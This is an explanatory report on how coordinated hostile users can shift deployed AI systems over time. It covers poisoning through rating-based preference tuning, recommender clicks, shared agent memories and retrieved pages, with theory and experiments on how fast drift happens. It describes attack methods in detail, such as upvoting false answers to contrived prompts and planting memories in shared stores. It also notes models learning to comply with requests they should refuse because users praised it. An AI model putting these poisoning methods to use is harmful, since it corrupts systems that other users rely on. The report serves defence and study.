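# How Fast Hostile Users Can Change a Deployed AI System

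## How deployed systems learn from users, and how to measure the speed of drift

Many AI systems keep changing after release because their operators feed user behavior back into them. Chatbot companies train new versions on user ratings, video and shopping sites retrain their recommenders on clicks, and coding assistants store facts from one session for use in the next. This keeps a system adapted to its users, but it also gives them some influence over how it behaves. Some users mean harm, as Microsoft learned in 2016 from its chatbot Tay. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone feeds a learning system data chosen to change what it learns.

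Drift is a lasting change in how a system behaves towards all its users, caused by input from some of them. Its speed depends heavily on the feedback path, the route by which user input changes later behaviour. The four common paths differ in what they alter, whom the change reaches, and the update interval, which is the time between changes to the live system.

### Ratings and preference tuning

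A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. When a user clicks thumbs-up, the system logs the rating with the conversation, and the rating affects the weights only when the operator trains on that log. This training, called preference tuning, pushes the model towards responses like those people rated well and away from responses like those they rated badly.

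OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and reward signals score them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

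People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings and score the answers instead. In the standard method, annotators choose between two responses, A and B. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ matches how often people prefer A. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a score 2 points higher for A gives about 88%.

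Ordinary users seldom compare answers. They sometimes press a feedback button, but more often they don't. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They gave its score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). The heavier weight raised Love reactions by 28% in a live test. Optimising too hard for that reward taught the model to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" A reward model generalises from the ratings it gets, so a batch of hostile ratings can shift the scores of many replies that no attacker rated. Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to limit their effect. The safety reward is a reasonable guard against dangerous content, but a poor one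 against, for example, a false claim about a company.

Two direct methods do without the reward model. Both measure how far training has moved the model on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$m(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training answers $x$ with $y$, and $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, set the two training losses side by side. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a pair of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

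$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta[m(y_w) - m(y_l)]\big).$$

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only one response and one verdict $f$, which is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, and minimises

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta[m(y) - z_0]\big).$$

The baseline $z_0$ is how far, on average, the model has already moved from the reference, and the constant $\beta$ sets how soon further movement stops improving the training objective. KTO therefore raises or lowers the probability of a single answer, while DPO widens the gap between two answers.

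KTO suits the data that products actually collect, since most user feedback arrives unpaired, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It also suits an attacker, who needs only the rating button. *KTO* (2024) argues that the method tends to ignore ratings that are very hard to fit. This offers some protection against stray mistakes, but probably not against hundreds of consistent ratings from a coordinated group.

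Every method produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the operator can deploy or later restore. Once deployed, it reaches everyone who uses the product. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year to May 2025, or roughly one every ten weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta deployed eight versions of its social chatbots between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The coding company Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

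A training pipeline can limit how much user ratings affect a model's weights. Meta's pipeline prunes prompts that closely resemble one another, so if a group pasted the same prompt a thousand times, most of the copies would probably be removed. It also limits any one chatbot character to 3% of the selected conversations. Paid annotators supply the main reward because user signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering. Predictions of a thumbs-up only help to choose training examples.

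### Clicks and recommenders

A recommender scores each item by the chance that a given user will click, watch or buy it. Large ones keep embedding tables, with a row of numbers for every user and every item, and a neural network that combines the rows into a score. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The system logs each click and pairs it with the data it had when it displayed the item, which produces a training example. A training machine reads the example from a queue and adjusts the rows for that user and item. About once a minute, the training machines send the changed rows to the machines that serve users. The neural network's weights change more slowly, and ByteDance copies them across once a day.

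A user's row mostly affects that user's own recommendations, while an item's row affects its score for everybody, which makes it worth attacking. Two of Monolith's memory-saving rules happen to limit such an attack. An item gets a row only after it has appeared a set number of times, so clicks on a new item don't affect its score until then. Rows also expire after a period without use, so the effect of promoting an otherwise unpopular item disappears unless someone keeps promoting it.

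Update intervals for recommenders run from a minute to a week:

- In Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), the delay before an update goes live falls from three to six hours in 2021–22 to 10–30 minutes by 2023, and to about one minute since 2024.
- Netflix's homepage model in *GenPage* (2026) trains each day from the previous day's checkpoint. The new day's data goes in with a sample of older data, which should dilute a one-day burst of clicks.
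- *TGR* (2026) describes an industrial recommender that gets a new model roughly weekly.

Companies shorten the interval between updates because fresh models predict better. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training gave a 14–18% higher AUC each day than batch training. AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks clicked items above the rest. Shortening an already short interval seems to help less. On a public set of advertising clicks, average AUC was 79.66 with updates every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with half-hourly updates.

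### Sentences in an agent's memory

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often keep written notes between sessions. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put online in 2022, uses a simple version of this mechanism. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a module that condenses the user's last message into a short statement and stores it, so that a remark about a black cat becomes "I have a black cat". In later turns, the model determines whether to consult the store and, if so, selects a memory and adds it to its input before replying. This process changes the stored text but not the model's weights.

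A stored memory can affect only the users who share the store. ChatGPT's memory belongs to one account. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes both facts that users ask ChatGPT to save and insights it gathers from their past chats, and OpenAI has since added a background process that curates these memories unprompted. A false entry may mislead the account's owner, but it doesn't reach other users, so it is not drift. GitHub's *Copilot Memory* has a private part for personal preferences and a shared part for facts about a repository, where a project's code is stored. Everyone with access to Copilot Memory for that repository gets the shared facts.

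Copilot's agents also share memories with each other. In an example from GitHub (2026), a code-review agent stores a project's logging format, and a command-line assistant later uses it to find the right log file. One planted sentence could therefore mislead a whole team, and GitHub lists maliciously injected memories among its main concerns. Copilot checks a memory against the current code before using it, and memories expire after 28 days, according to the preview announcement from GitHub (2026). A new memory can be used without a training run, so the update interval can be as short as the time until the next session that reads the store.

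### Public posts that a chatbot retrieves

An attacker can also change a chatbot's answers without talking to it. At each turn, BlenderBot 3 decides whether to search the internet. If it does, it writes a query, gets documents from an outside search engine, and bases its reply on a relevant passage copied from them. Anyone who can publish a page that ranks well for the query can supply that passage.

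Here too, the model's weights do not change. The new text sits in a search index, which the chatbot's operator may not control, and reaches every user whose question retrieves it. The update interval is the time the search engine takes to index a new page. The effect lasts until the page disappears or drops down the results.

### Hostile drift, ordinary drift and tricks within one conversation

Most change in these systems is what the operator wants. Users' interests change, which engineers call concept drift, and recommenders retrain to keep up. Liu and colleagues write that a user's enthusiasm can shift from one minute to the next. Drift becomes hostile when a coordinated group supplies inputs to push the system in a direction its operator does not want.

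Ordinary learning and hostile manipulation can look alike in a system's parameters. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes of ordinary training. An alarm triggered whenever many parameters changed would therefore go off constantly. The operator has to look at which behaviour changed and whose inputs changed it.

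User feedback can have unwelcome effects even when users don't coordinate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real chats and found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Reading through them, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on this praise would teach a model to comply with such requests.

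Tricking a model within one conversation is different from drift. In prompt injection, untrusted text in a model's input overrides the operator's instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it separately from "live data poisoning", which covers manipulated feedback and poisoned content, and from "model drift", which covers feedback loops, online updates and refreshed search indexes. An injection typed into one chat can do damage there, but it ends with the chat and doesn't change other users' answers. It leads to drift only if something carries it out of the conversation, such as a thumbs-up on the bad answer that later enters training, or a note in a shared memory. GenPage is a harmless parallel. A Netflix user's latest actions quickly changed that user's own homepage, and the effect faded after a day or two.

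### Inputs, updates and hours

"How fast" has at least three meanings. One can count the hostile inputs needed, the updates that pass, or the hours on the clock.

Each kind of evidence tends to use its own unit. Theoretical work usually counts rounds of updating, under an assumed attacker share (the fraction of incoming users or data that the group controls). Experiments on language models count inputs. Hillel and colleagues, for instance, report the number of hostile ratings and their ratio to ordinary ones, but such results don't show how many days an attack would take. Studies of rankings report accounts or interactions, often along with the hours or days involved. Companies' release records show the dates of updates, and therefore the intervals between them, but rarely show how much hostile input arrived in between. Accounts of incidents give hours, often counted until the operator stepped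 in, which means they include the detection delay (the time from the start of drift to the operator recognising it).

Converting inputs into hours takes two more facts, the rate at which feedback arrives and the update interval. Suppose an attack needs a dose of $D$ hostile inputs, where dose means the absolute number that reach the learning process, and the group gets $h$ of them per hour past the filters. Then

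$$\text{hours} \approx \frac{D}{h} + \text{wait for the next update} + \text{time to train and test}.$$

A hypothetical attack needs 200 ratings, which 20 accounts submit in one day by leaving ten each. If the operator updates the system every five hours, the ratings are spread across about five updates, and the attack takes full effect a little over a day after it began, provided the ratings' effects add up across updates. If the operator updates every ten weeks, all 200 ratings can go into a single update, but they can wait most of ten weeks to take effect. The second attack is five times as fast when measured in updates, but may be dozens of times slower in hours.

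The rate of ordinary feedback also determines how long the operator needs to fill a training set and what share of it comes from attackers. At Meta, only about 0.1% of chatbot messages received a Love reaction. Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples, a tenth of them positive. At a 0.1% reaction rate, collecting those 100,000 positive examples would take about 100 million messages, or ten days for a service that sends an assumed ten million messages a day. Each round of reinforcement learning took one to two days on 256 processors, so collection would take longer than training.

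The scarcity of ratings also helps attackers. If hostile accounts receive just 0.1% of all messages but react to every one, they leave about as many reactions as all other users combined, and the attacker share of positive ratings is close to half. Capping how many ratings from each account count would cut that share sharply, unless the group can open more accounts.

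## What theory says about the speed and limits of drift

The simplest system that learns from its users keeps a running average. A shop might store one number for each product, an estimate of how good it is, and move that number slightly towards every new rating:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\eta)\times\text{old estimate} + \eta\times\text{new input}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the weight of the new input. At $\eta = 0.01$, the latest rating counts for 1% of the estimate and everything before it for 99%. Large models are far more complicated, but much of the theory of drift starts from this equation or a similar one.

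### How far and how fast a running average drifts

Suppose that honest inputs average 0 and that the estimate starts at 0. A coordinated group supplies a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, and each of its inputs has the value $D$. (Here $D$ is the size of one hostile input, not a dose.) The average input is then $\varepsilon D$, and the expected estimate $m_t$ after $t$ updates follows

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,m_t + \eta\,\varepsilon D.$$

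Subtracting $\varepsilon D$ from both sides gives $m_{t+1} - \varepsilon D = (1-\eta)(m_t - \varepsilon D)$. Every update therefore closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the estimate and $\varepsilon D$. After $t$ updates a fraction $(1-\eta)^t$ of the original gap remains, and the expected drift is

$$m_t = \varepsilon D\,[1-(1-\eta)^t].$$

Take $\eta = 0.01$, an attacker share of 5% and hostile inputs of size 10. The drift can never exceed $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ on average, however long the attack lasts. It reaches half of that ceiling after about 69 updates, because $0.99^{69}$ is about one half. If the system starts to do harm at 0.2, the attack needs about 51 updates. How long that takes depends on the update interval:

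| Update interval | Time to reach 0.2 (51 updates) | Time to reach half the ceiling (69 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 days | 3 days |
| Five hours | 11 days | 14 days |
| One month | 4¼ years | 5¾ years |

The monthly row looks safer than it is because it gives new data the same 1% weight as an hourly update, although a monthly update usually learns from a whole month of data. In 30 days, 720 hourly updates at 1% each replace 99.9% of the old estimate. A single monthly update that gave the month's data the same total weight would move the estimate almost to 0.5 in one step. A long interval protects a system mainly by delaying the change and giving the operator time to inspect the data.

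Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the expected drift reach the harmful level of 0.2 after 26 updates instead of 51, but leaves the ceiling at 0.5. Cutting the attacker share to 1% lowers the ceiling to 0.1, so the expected drift never reaches 0.2 at any learning rate. The learning rate affects only how fast the system approaches the ceiling set by the attacker share. The time to reach a fixed level of harm depends on both, because a higher ceiling makes the early steps larger. At a 10% share and a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the expected drift passes 0.2 after 23 updates.

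The ceiling on drift also depends on the size of each hostile input. If the operator caps the size of every input at 3, the ceiling falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The cap does not affect honest users if their inputs are smaller than 3.

These figures are averages over a steady attack, but a group can also send its inputs in a burst. If each update handles one input, three hostile inputs in a row move the estimate from 0 to almost 0.3. Half of that shift fades over the next 69 updates unless the group sends more hostile inputs. A few inputs can therefore do brief harm, but lasting drift requires a sustained share of the inputs. Averaging many inputs into each update makes such bursts much weaker.

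### What old data and filters do to an attack

Real systems often discard inputs that look abnormal, which limits how large a hostile input can be. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly an attacker can move a system with such a filter. Their system guards a web server. It represents each request as a point in space, averages past requests to get a centroid, and raises an alarm at any request further than a fixed radius from the centroid. It updates the centroid with the requests it accepts, to keep up with changes in normal traffic.

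The attacker wants the system to accept an exploit that lies outside the radius. The attacker always knows the centroid and can add requests but not alter existing ones. The best strategy is to place each request at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. The centroid then moves a little that way and the accepted region moves with it, so the next hostile request can sit slightly further out.

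The effort needed to move the centroid depends on what the system does with old data. Let $n$ be the number of points the system starts with and $i$ the number that have arrived since. The centroid's displacement is given in radii.

| Memory and attacker share | Displacement after $i$ new points | Points needed to move one radius, if $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, all new points hostile | at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ | about 1,720 |
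| Fixed window, all new points hostile | $i/n$ | 1,000 |
| Fixed window, share $\varepsilon = 5\%$ hostile | $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}\right)^i\right]$ on average | never reached on average |

When the system keeps every data point, each new point has less weight than the one before: $1/(n+1)$, then $1/(n+2)$, and so on. The sum of these weights grows only logarithmically, so the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centroid must move. Moving it two radii takes about 6,400 points, and three takes about 19,100. But changes in honest users' traffic also have less and less effect, which defeats the purpose of continuing to learn.

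With a fixed window, a new point always has weight $1/n$, and an attacker needs just 3,000 points to move the centroid three radii. The choice of which old point to drop makes little difference. Dropping the one nearest to the new point preserves variety, but in simulations the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. In a test on real web traffic with 250 training points, every exploit got through by the time the attacker had replaced 35% of those points.

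Honest traffic limits the drift because it keeps pulling the centroid back. The formula in the table's last row has the same form as the one for the running average, with a learning rate of $(1-\varepsilon)/n$ and a ceiling of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ radii. If 5% of the points are hostile ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), the ceiling is 0.053 radii. With a window of 1,000, the centroid moves half that distance after about 730 points, of which about 36 are hostile. Doubling the window doubles the number of points needed but does not change the ceiling.

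The moving filter helps the attacker, but only slightly when the hostile share of traffic is small. If hostile points had to stay within one radius of the original centroid, the ceiling would be $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. At a 5% hostile share, the ceiling is 0.050 with a fixed filter and 0.053 with a moving one. When half the traffic is hostile, the ceilings are 0.5 and 1.

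Kloft and Laskov used the formula to calculate what share of traffic an attacker would need for each of 20 types of exploit, and got values from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated the hardest case, where the predicted threshold was 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. That is a close match for a formula with no fitted constants, though the system was a simple average of the kind the formula describes.

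One weakness remains. As the centroid moves, some honest requests fall outside the accepted region, the system stops learning from them, and the attacker's share of what it does learn from goes up. The proposed remedy is to cap the false-alarm rate at some level $\alpha$. If the rate exceeds the cap, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The ceiling on average displacement is then

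$$\frac{\varepsilon + \alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)},$$

or 0.058 radii for a 5% share and a cap of 0.5%. To measure the false-alarm rate reliably, the operator can hold new data back, for 24 hours for example, before the system learns from it.

### Cheap attacks on systems that choose what to show

These ceilings exist because honest users keep supplying data that contradicts the attacker's. A recommender can lose that protection because it gets clicks only on the items it shows. If an attack makes a good item look bad, the system stops showing it and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

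Theorists study this problem with bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. A news site might use one to pick headlines, counting each click as a reward. An epsilon-greedy algorithm usually picks the option with the best average so far but occasionally picks one at random, which it does less often over time. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries that option more.

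*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can control either algorithm with little interference. The attacker sits between the users and the algorithm and wants it to favour a poor option, the target. The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged, but whenever the algorithm tries another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's.

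An attacker who lowers the rewards of the other options needs to make few changes, because the algorithm seldom tries options that look bad. If epsilon-greedy explores with a probability proportional to $1/t$ in round $t$, the expected number of exploratory choices over $T$ rounds is proportional to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$, which is about $\ln T$. The attacker acts only in those rounds, so the total change to the rewards also grows with $\ln T$. Between 10,000 and 10 million rounds, $\ln T$ rises from 9.2 to 16.1, so controlling a thousand times as many rounds takes about 75% more total change. Raising the target's rewards instead would take much more, because the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round.

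In a simulation with two options, the epsilon-greedy algorithm chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds when attacked, compared with 6 when not. UCB chose it in all but two of 10 million rounds when attacked, compared with 156 when not. Most of the effort in attacking UCB came near the beginning. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) describes an attack on UCB that takes slightly less effort and proves that it can hardly be improved.

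Ordinary users have much less power than this attacker, who sees every reward and can change it by any amount. A user controls only their own clicks, and a click is either 0 or 1. Suppose a group makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the audience, never clicks on item A and always clicks on item B. If honest users click on them at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the system measures $(1-\varepsilon)p_A$ and $(1-\varepsilon)p_B + \varepsilon$. The group reverses the order only if

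$$p_A - p_B < \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is the same ceiling as for the web filter. At a 5% share the group can overturn a lead of up to 5.3 percentage points. That would be enough to put an item with a 6% click rate above one with 10%, and where most items get clicks only a few percent of the time, it covers nearly every pair.

In some decision problems, no attack can succeed with only a little tampering. In a basic bandit, an attacker can lower one option's payoff without affecting the others. When options share features, the change can also affect the target, which is the option the attacker wants the system to choose. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact test for one class of problems, in which a system makes a series of decisions and its rewards depend linearly on known features. The test finds the largest margin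 by which an attacker could make the target behaviour look best without changing the rewards for that behaviour. If the margin is positive, the total tampering needed grows more slowly than time. Otherwise it grows in proportion to time, even against standard algorithms with no defences. The test also predicted which of several more realistic environments were easy to attack, after the researchers approximated them with linear features. The proof does not extend to the original environments.

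### Bandits that tolerate some corruption

A short attack at the start can permanently mislead a standard bandit algorithm. One common method tries every option in turn and drops an option for good once its estimated payoff is clearly below another's. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an attacker can make it drop the best option by corrupting only a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. In online advertising, for example, bots can run searches that bring up a competitor's ad and never click on it.

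Their defence runs two copies of the method at different speeds. The fast copy learns from most rounds and settles quickly on an option. The slow copy learns from a random fraction $1/C$ of rounds, so on average only about one unit of corruption reaches it. Here $C$ is the total corruption, which is the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round, added up over all rounds. When the slow copy drops an option, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no options left, the system uses one that the slow copy has not dropped.

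Because an operator rarely knows $C$ in advance, the full algorithm runs about $\log T$ copies, each learning from half as many rounds as the one before, so that at least one learns slowly enough to tolerate whatever corruption occurs. Eliminating an option whose payoff is $\Delta$ below the best takes $C/\Delta^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds doubles if the corruption doubles and quadruples if the gap halves.

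The algorithm's total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to $C$. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth if it keeps the usual logarithmic loss on honest data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that algorithms for fully hostile environments often have much weaker guarantees. An operator would have to accept those weaker guarantees even if nobody attacked. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the approach to cascading bandits, which model users working their way down a ranked list.

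The robust algorithm keeps the damage proportional to the total amount of corruption. Without it, a few early clicks could do permanent harm. The limit on how far a running average can drift depends instead on the attacker's share of the input.

### Why it helps to watch the system

An attacker who can only send inputs of a fixed size to a running average cannot increase the expected drift by watching it, since every input has the same weight when it arrives. Watching helps when an input's effect depends on the system's current state, as in the web filter with a fixed window. An attacker who supplies all of the filter's traffic can move the centroid by at most one radius if they keep sending requests at the edge of the original region, but can move it any distance if they follow the region as it moves.

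*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) began the systematic study of attacks on systems that learn from a stream of data. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) describes an attacker who sees the model after each update and chooses the next input based on it. Such attacks could be more severe than poisoning a dataset once.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time this saves. They attacked Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. The attacker wants the system to take particular actions in particular situations, and can change any reward by up to a fixed amount.

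An attacker who fixes the changes in advance has to wait for the system to reach each of those situations by chance, and in the worst case the wait grows exponentially with the number of situations. An attacker who can read the table uses the rewards to lead the system to the right situation, then changes what it does there. If there are few target situations and the cap is high enough, the time grows only polynomially.

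In an example with five situations in a row, the adaptive attack took about 30 steps and the fixed attack about 9,430. But the adaptive attack had a cap of 1 and the fixed attack a cap of 0.2, so watching does not explain the whole difference. In a fairer comparison, both attacks had a cap of 2 and the number of situations varied from 3 to 12. The adaptive attack's time grew in proportion to the number of situations, while the fixed attack's time grew roughly exponentially.

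The adaptive attack's advantage shrinks when each input has less influence. With that influence capped at 0.1, the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one. With a cap below 0.0069, neither kind of attack could sustain the target behaviour in the long run. Limiting the influence of each rating is therefore worth doing even if it doesn't stop an attack outright, because it removes much of what an attacker gains from watching.

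*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studied a trained model that kept learning from new examples while an attacker altered their labels. On simple models, an attacker who looked only one step ahead did nearly as well as one who knew all the future data.

In one analysis, the attacker weighs the benefit of moving the model against a penalty $p$ for altering labels. A linear model trained in very large batches ends up a fraction $1/(1+p)$ of the way from the correct model to the one the attacker wants. If the attacker can alter only a share $\varepsilon$ of each batch, the fraction becomes $1/(1+p/\varepsilon)$, so a 5% share has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 20.

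Smaller batches help the attacker, who can then fit the alteration more closely to each batch's examples. Under the formula, an attacker who controls every label ($p = 1$) moves the model 50% of the way to the target with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% with single examples. A system that updates after every few inputs may therefore drift further as well as sooner. An attacker who can tailor the alteration to each example gets the full effect at any batch size.

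A small change in the model can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. When the attacker aims to reverse every label, the linear model moves smoothly towards the target, but its accuracy drops from 100% to zero as it passes the halfway point. Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar collapse in image classifiers, including the neural network LeNet, and VGG11 and ResNet18 networks in which they retrained only the last layer. An operator who watched only accuracy might notice little until the model was close to the point of collapse.

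### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate a certificate, a proven limit on the harm that any attacker can do under stated rules. At each step, the system receives one data point. With probability $\varepsilon$ the attacker chooses it from an allowed set $\mathcal{A}$, and otherwise it comes from a fixed distribution of honest data. The attacker can see everything the system has done so far and use any strategy.

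Let $\theta$ be the system's current state, $\theta'$ its state after the next update and $\ell(\theta)$ the harm it does in state $\theta$. The main theorem states that for any function $\lambda$ of the state,

$$\text{long-run average harm} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\; z \in \mathcal{A}} \big\{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta)\big\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's chosen data point.

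The proof uses linear programming, but the limit also follows from a simpler argument. Let $c$ be the right-hand side. At every step, the harm is at most $c$ minus the expected change in $\lambda$. Over many steps, the changes in $\lambda$ add up to the difference between its last and first values. If $\lambda$ stays within bounds, dividing by the number of steps makes this difference negligible, so the average harm is at most $c$. Any choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, but finding one that gives a low limit takes skill.

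The running average shows how this works. Let the harm be the estimate itself, allow hostile inputs between $-D$ and $D$, and choose $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$. The expected next estimate is $(1-\eta)\theta + \eta\varepsilon z$, so the expression in braces becomes

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\theta + \eta\varepsilon z}{\eta} - \frac{\theta}{\eta} + \theta = \varepsilon z \le \varepsilon D.$$

With the earlier numbers, the certificate is 0.5, equal to the maximum drift from the simple attack. Even an attacker who watches every update can't exceed that drift in the long run, because the limits on hostile inputs don't change when the estimate moves.

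Because the learning rate cancels out, the certificate is the same for a system that drifts in a day and one that takes ten years. It therefore bounds the system's long-run state, not its speed of drift. A severe attack that lasted a week would add nothing to an average over unlimited time. An operator who needs a guarantee about timing needs another method, such as temporal aggregation, in which models trained on different periods vote on the answer.

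Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for systems that estimate an average and for linear classifiers. They also used the certificates to choose settings that gave up some performance on honest data to lower the maximum harm an attack could do. In tests on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, every attack they tried did less harm than the certified maximum.

The test closest to a chatbot used HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses with human scores for qualities such as helpfulness. BERT, an older language model, turned each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the system learned a linear formula for predicting the score from them. Settings chosen with the certificate gave low limits on harm for both helpfulness and correctness, while poorly chosen settings gave high limits and let the attacks do more harm. This is evidence that the learning rate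 and similar settings affect how much hostile ratings can distort a reward model. But the test did not update BERT or train a chatbot on the resulting scores, so it does not show how much of the distortion would reach a chatbot's answers. The method has not yet been extended to deep learning.

### Where these assumptions fail for large neural networks

Every honest input to the running average helps correct the same estimate. A language model answers questions on millions of topics, and an honest rating of a recipe does little to correct a false claim about a company. The effect of an attack may therefore depend on the attackers' share of ratings on the topic they target. Suppose 200 of a million ratings are hostile, all about a small company that has only 50 honest ratings. The attackers supply 0.02% of all ratings but 80% of those about the company. This may partly explain why, in some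 experiments on language models, the absolute number of hostile inputs matters more than their share.

A rating also has no fixed effect on a network. Its effect depends on the network's current weights, the other examples in the batch and the learning rate, which developers usually change during training. A network therefore has no single figure like the 69 updates the running average takes to cover half the distance to its ceiling.

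In the running average, each update also starts from the result of the last one. Some chatbots learn this way, but a company can instead train each new version from the same clean base model. Drift then carries over only if the hostile ratings are still in the training data, and removing them before training the next version would remove most of their effect.

Real users change what they ask as a product changes, and some reward bad behaviour without coordination. Margiotta and colleagues and Bose and colleagues both assume that honest data comes from a fixed source that does not react to the system. If a drifting chatbot drives away the users who dislike its answers, the attackers' share rises, much as it does when the web filter starts rejecting honest traffic.

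The attackers in these proofs are usually stronger than real ones. Many can read the model's internal state, and some can change other people's feedback. Chatbot users can do neither, though they can question the model after each release and adjust their ratings based on what they find. A limit that holds against the stronger attackers also holds against chatbot users, as long as the proof's other assumptions are met. But the attack times don't carry over, and real users would probably need longer.

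A certificate is also hard to calculate for a large network, because the calculation must find the worst case over every possible setting of billions of weights. For linear models, Bose and colleagues turned that search into a problem that standard software can solve. No comparable method exists for a modern chatbot, so the only practical way to find out how many hostile ratings it takes to change one is to train the chatbot on such ratings and measure the result.

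## Experiments that train language models on hostile feedback

Several research groups have trained language models on hostile examples and measured what changed. Most of these models have between 1 and 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The groups usually mix hostile examples into a public dataset of ordinary ones, train the model once, and test it on new questions.

### An attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers

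In many poisoning experiments, the attacker writes the text that the model learns from. A chatbot's users can't do this, because the chatbot writes the answers. But *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, describes how users could gradually shift a model's behaviour without inside access by drawing out biased answers and giving them a thumbs-up.

Hillel and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. Their attacker chooses the prompts and rates the model's answers. The attack can work only if the model already gives the false answer some of the time, because the attacker can't upvote an answer that never appears. If the model always gives the false answer, training can't make it more common.

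A simple case shows where the attack is strongest. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker can upvote it in a fraction $p$ of attempts. Each upvote raises the log-odds of the false answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an amount roughly proportional to $1-p$. The average push per attempt is then proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 1/2$. At $p = 1\%$ it is about 25 times weaker. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the push but leaves the best value of $p$ unchanged.

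Hillel and colleagues therefore used contrived prompts that left the model roughly undecided between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time. Two open models with 7 billion weights each, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. The researchers did not train GPT-5, so its result shows only that the first step of the attack works on a stronger model.

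The second step is harder. Other users will never type the contrived prompt, so the attack affects them only if the model also repeats the false statement in answer to ordinary questions. A stronger version of the attack includes an ordinary question about the topic in the contrived prompt to link the false statement to that question.

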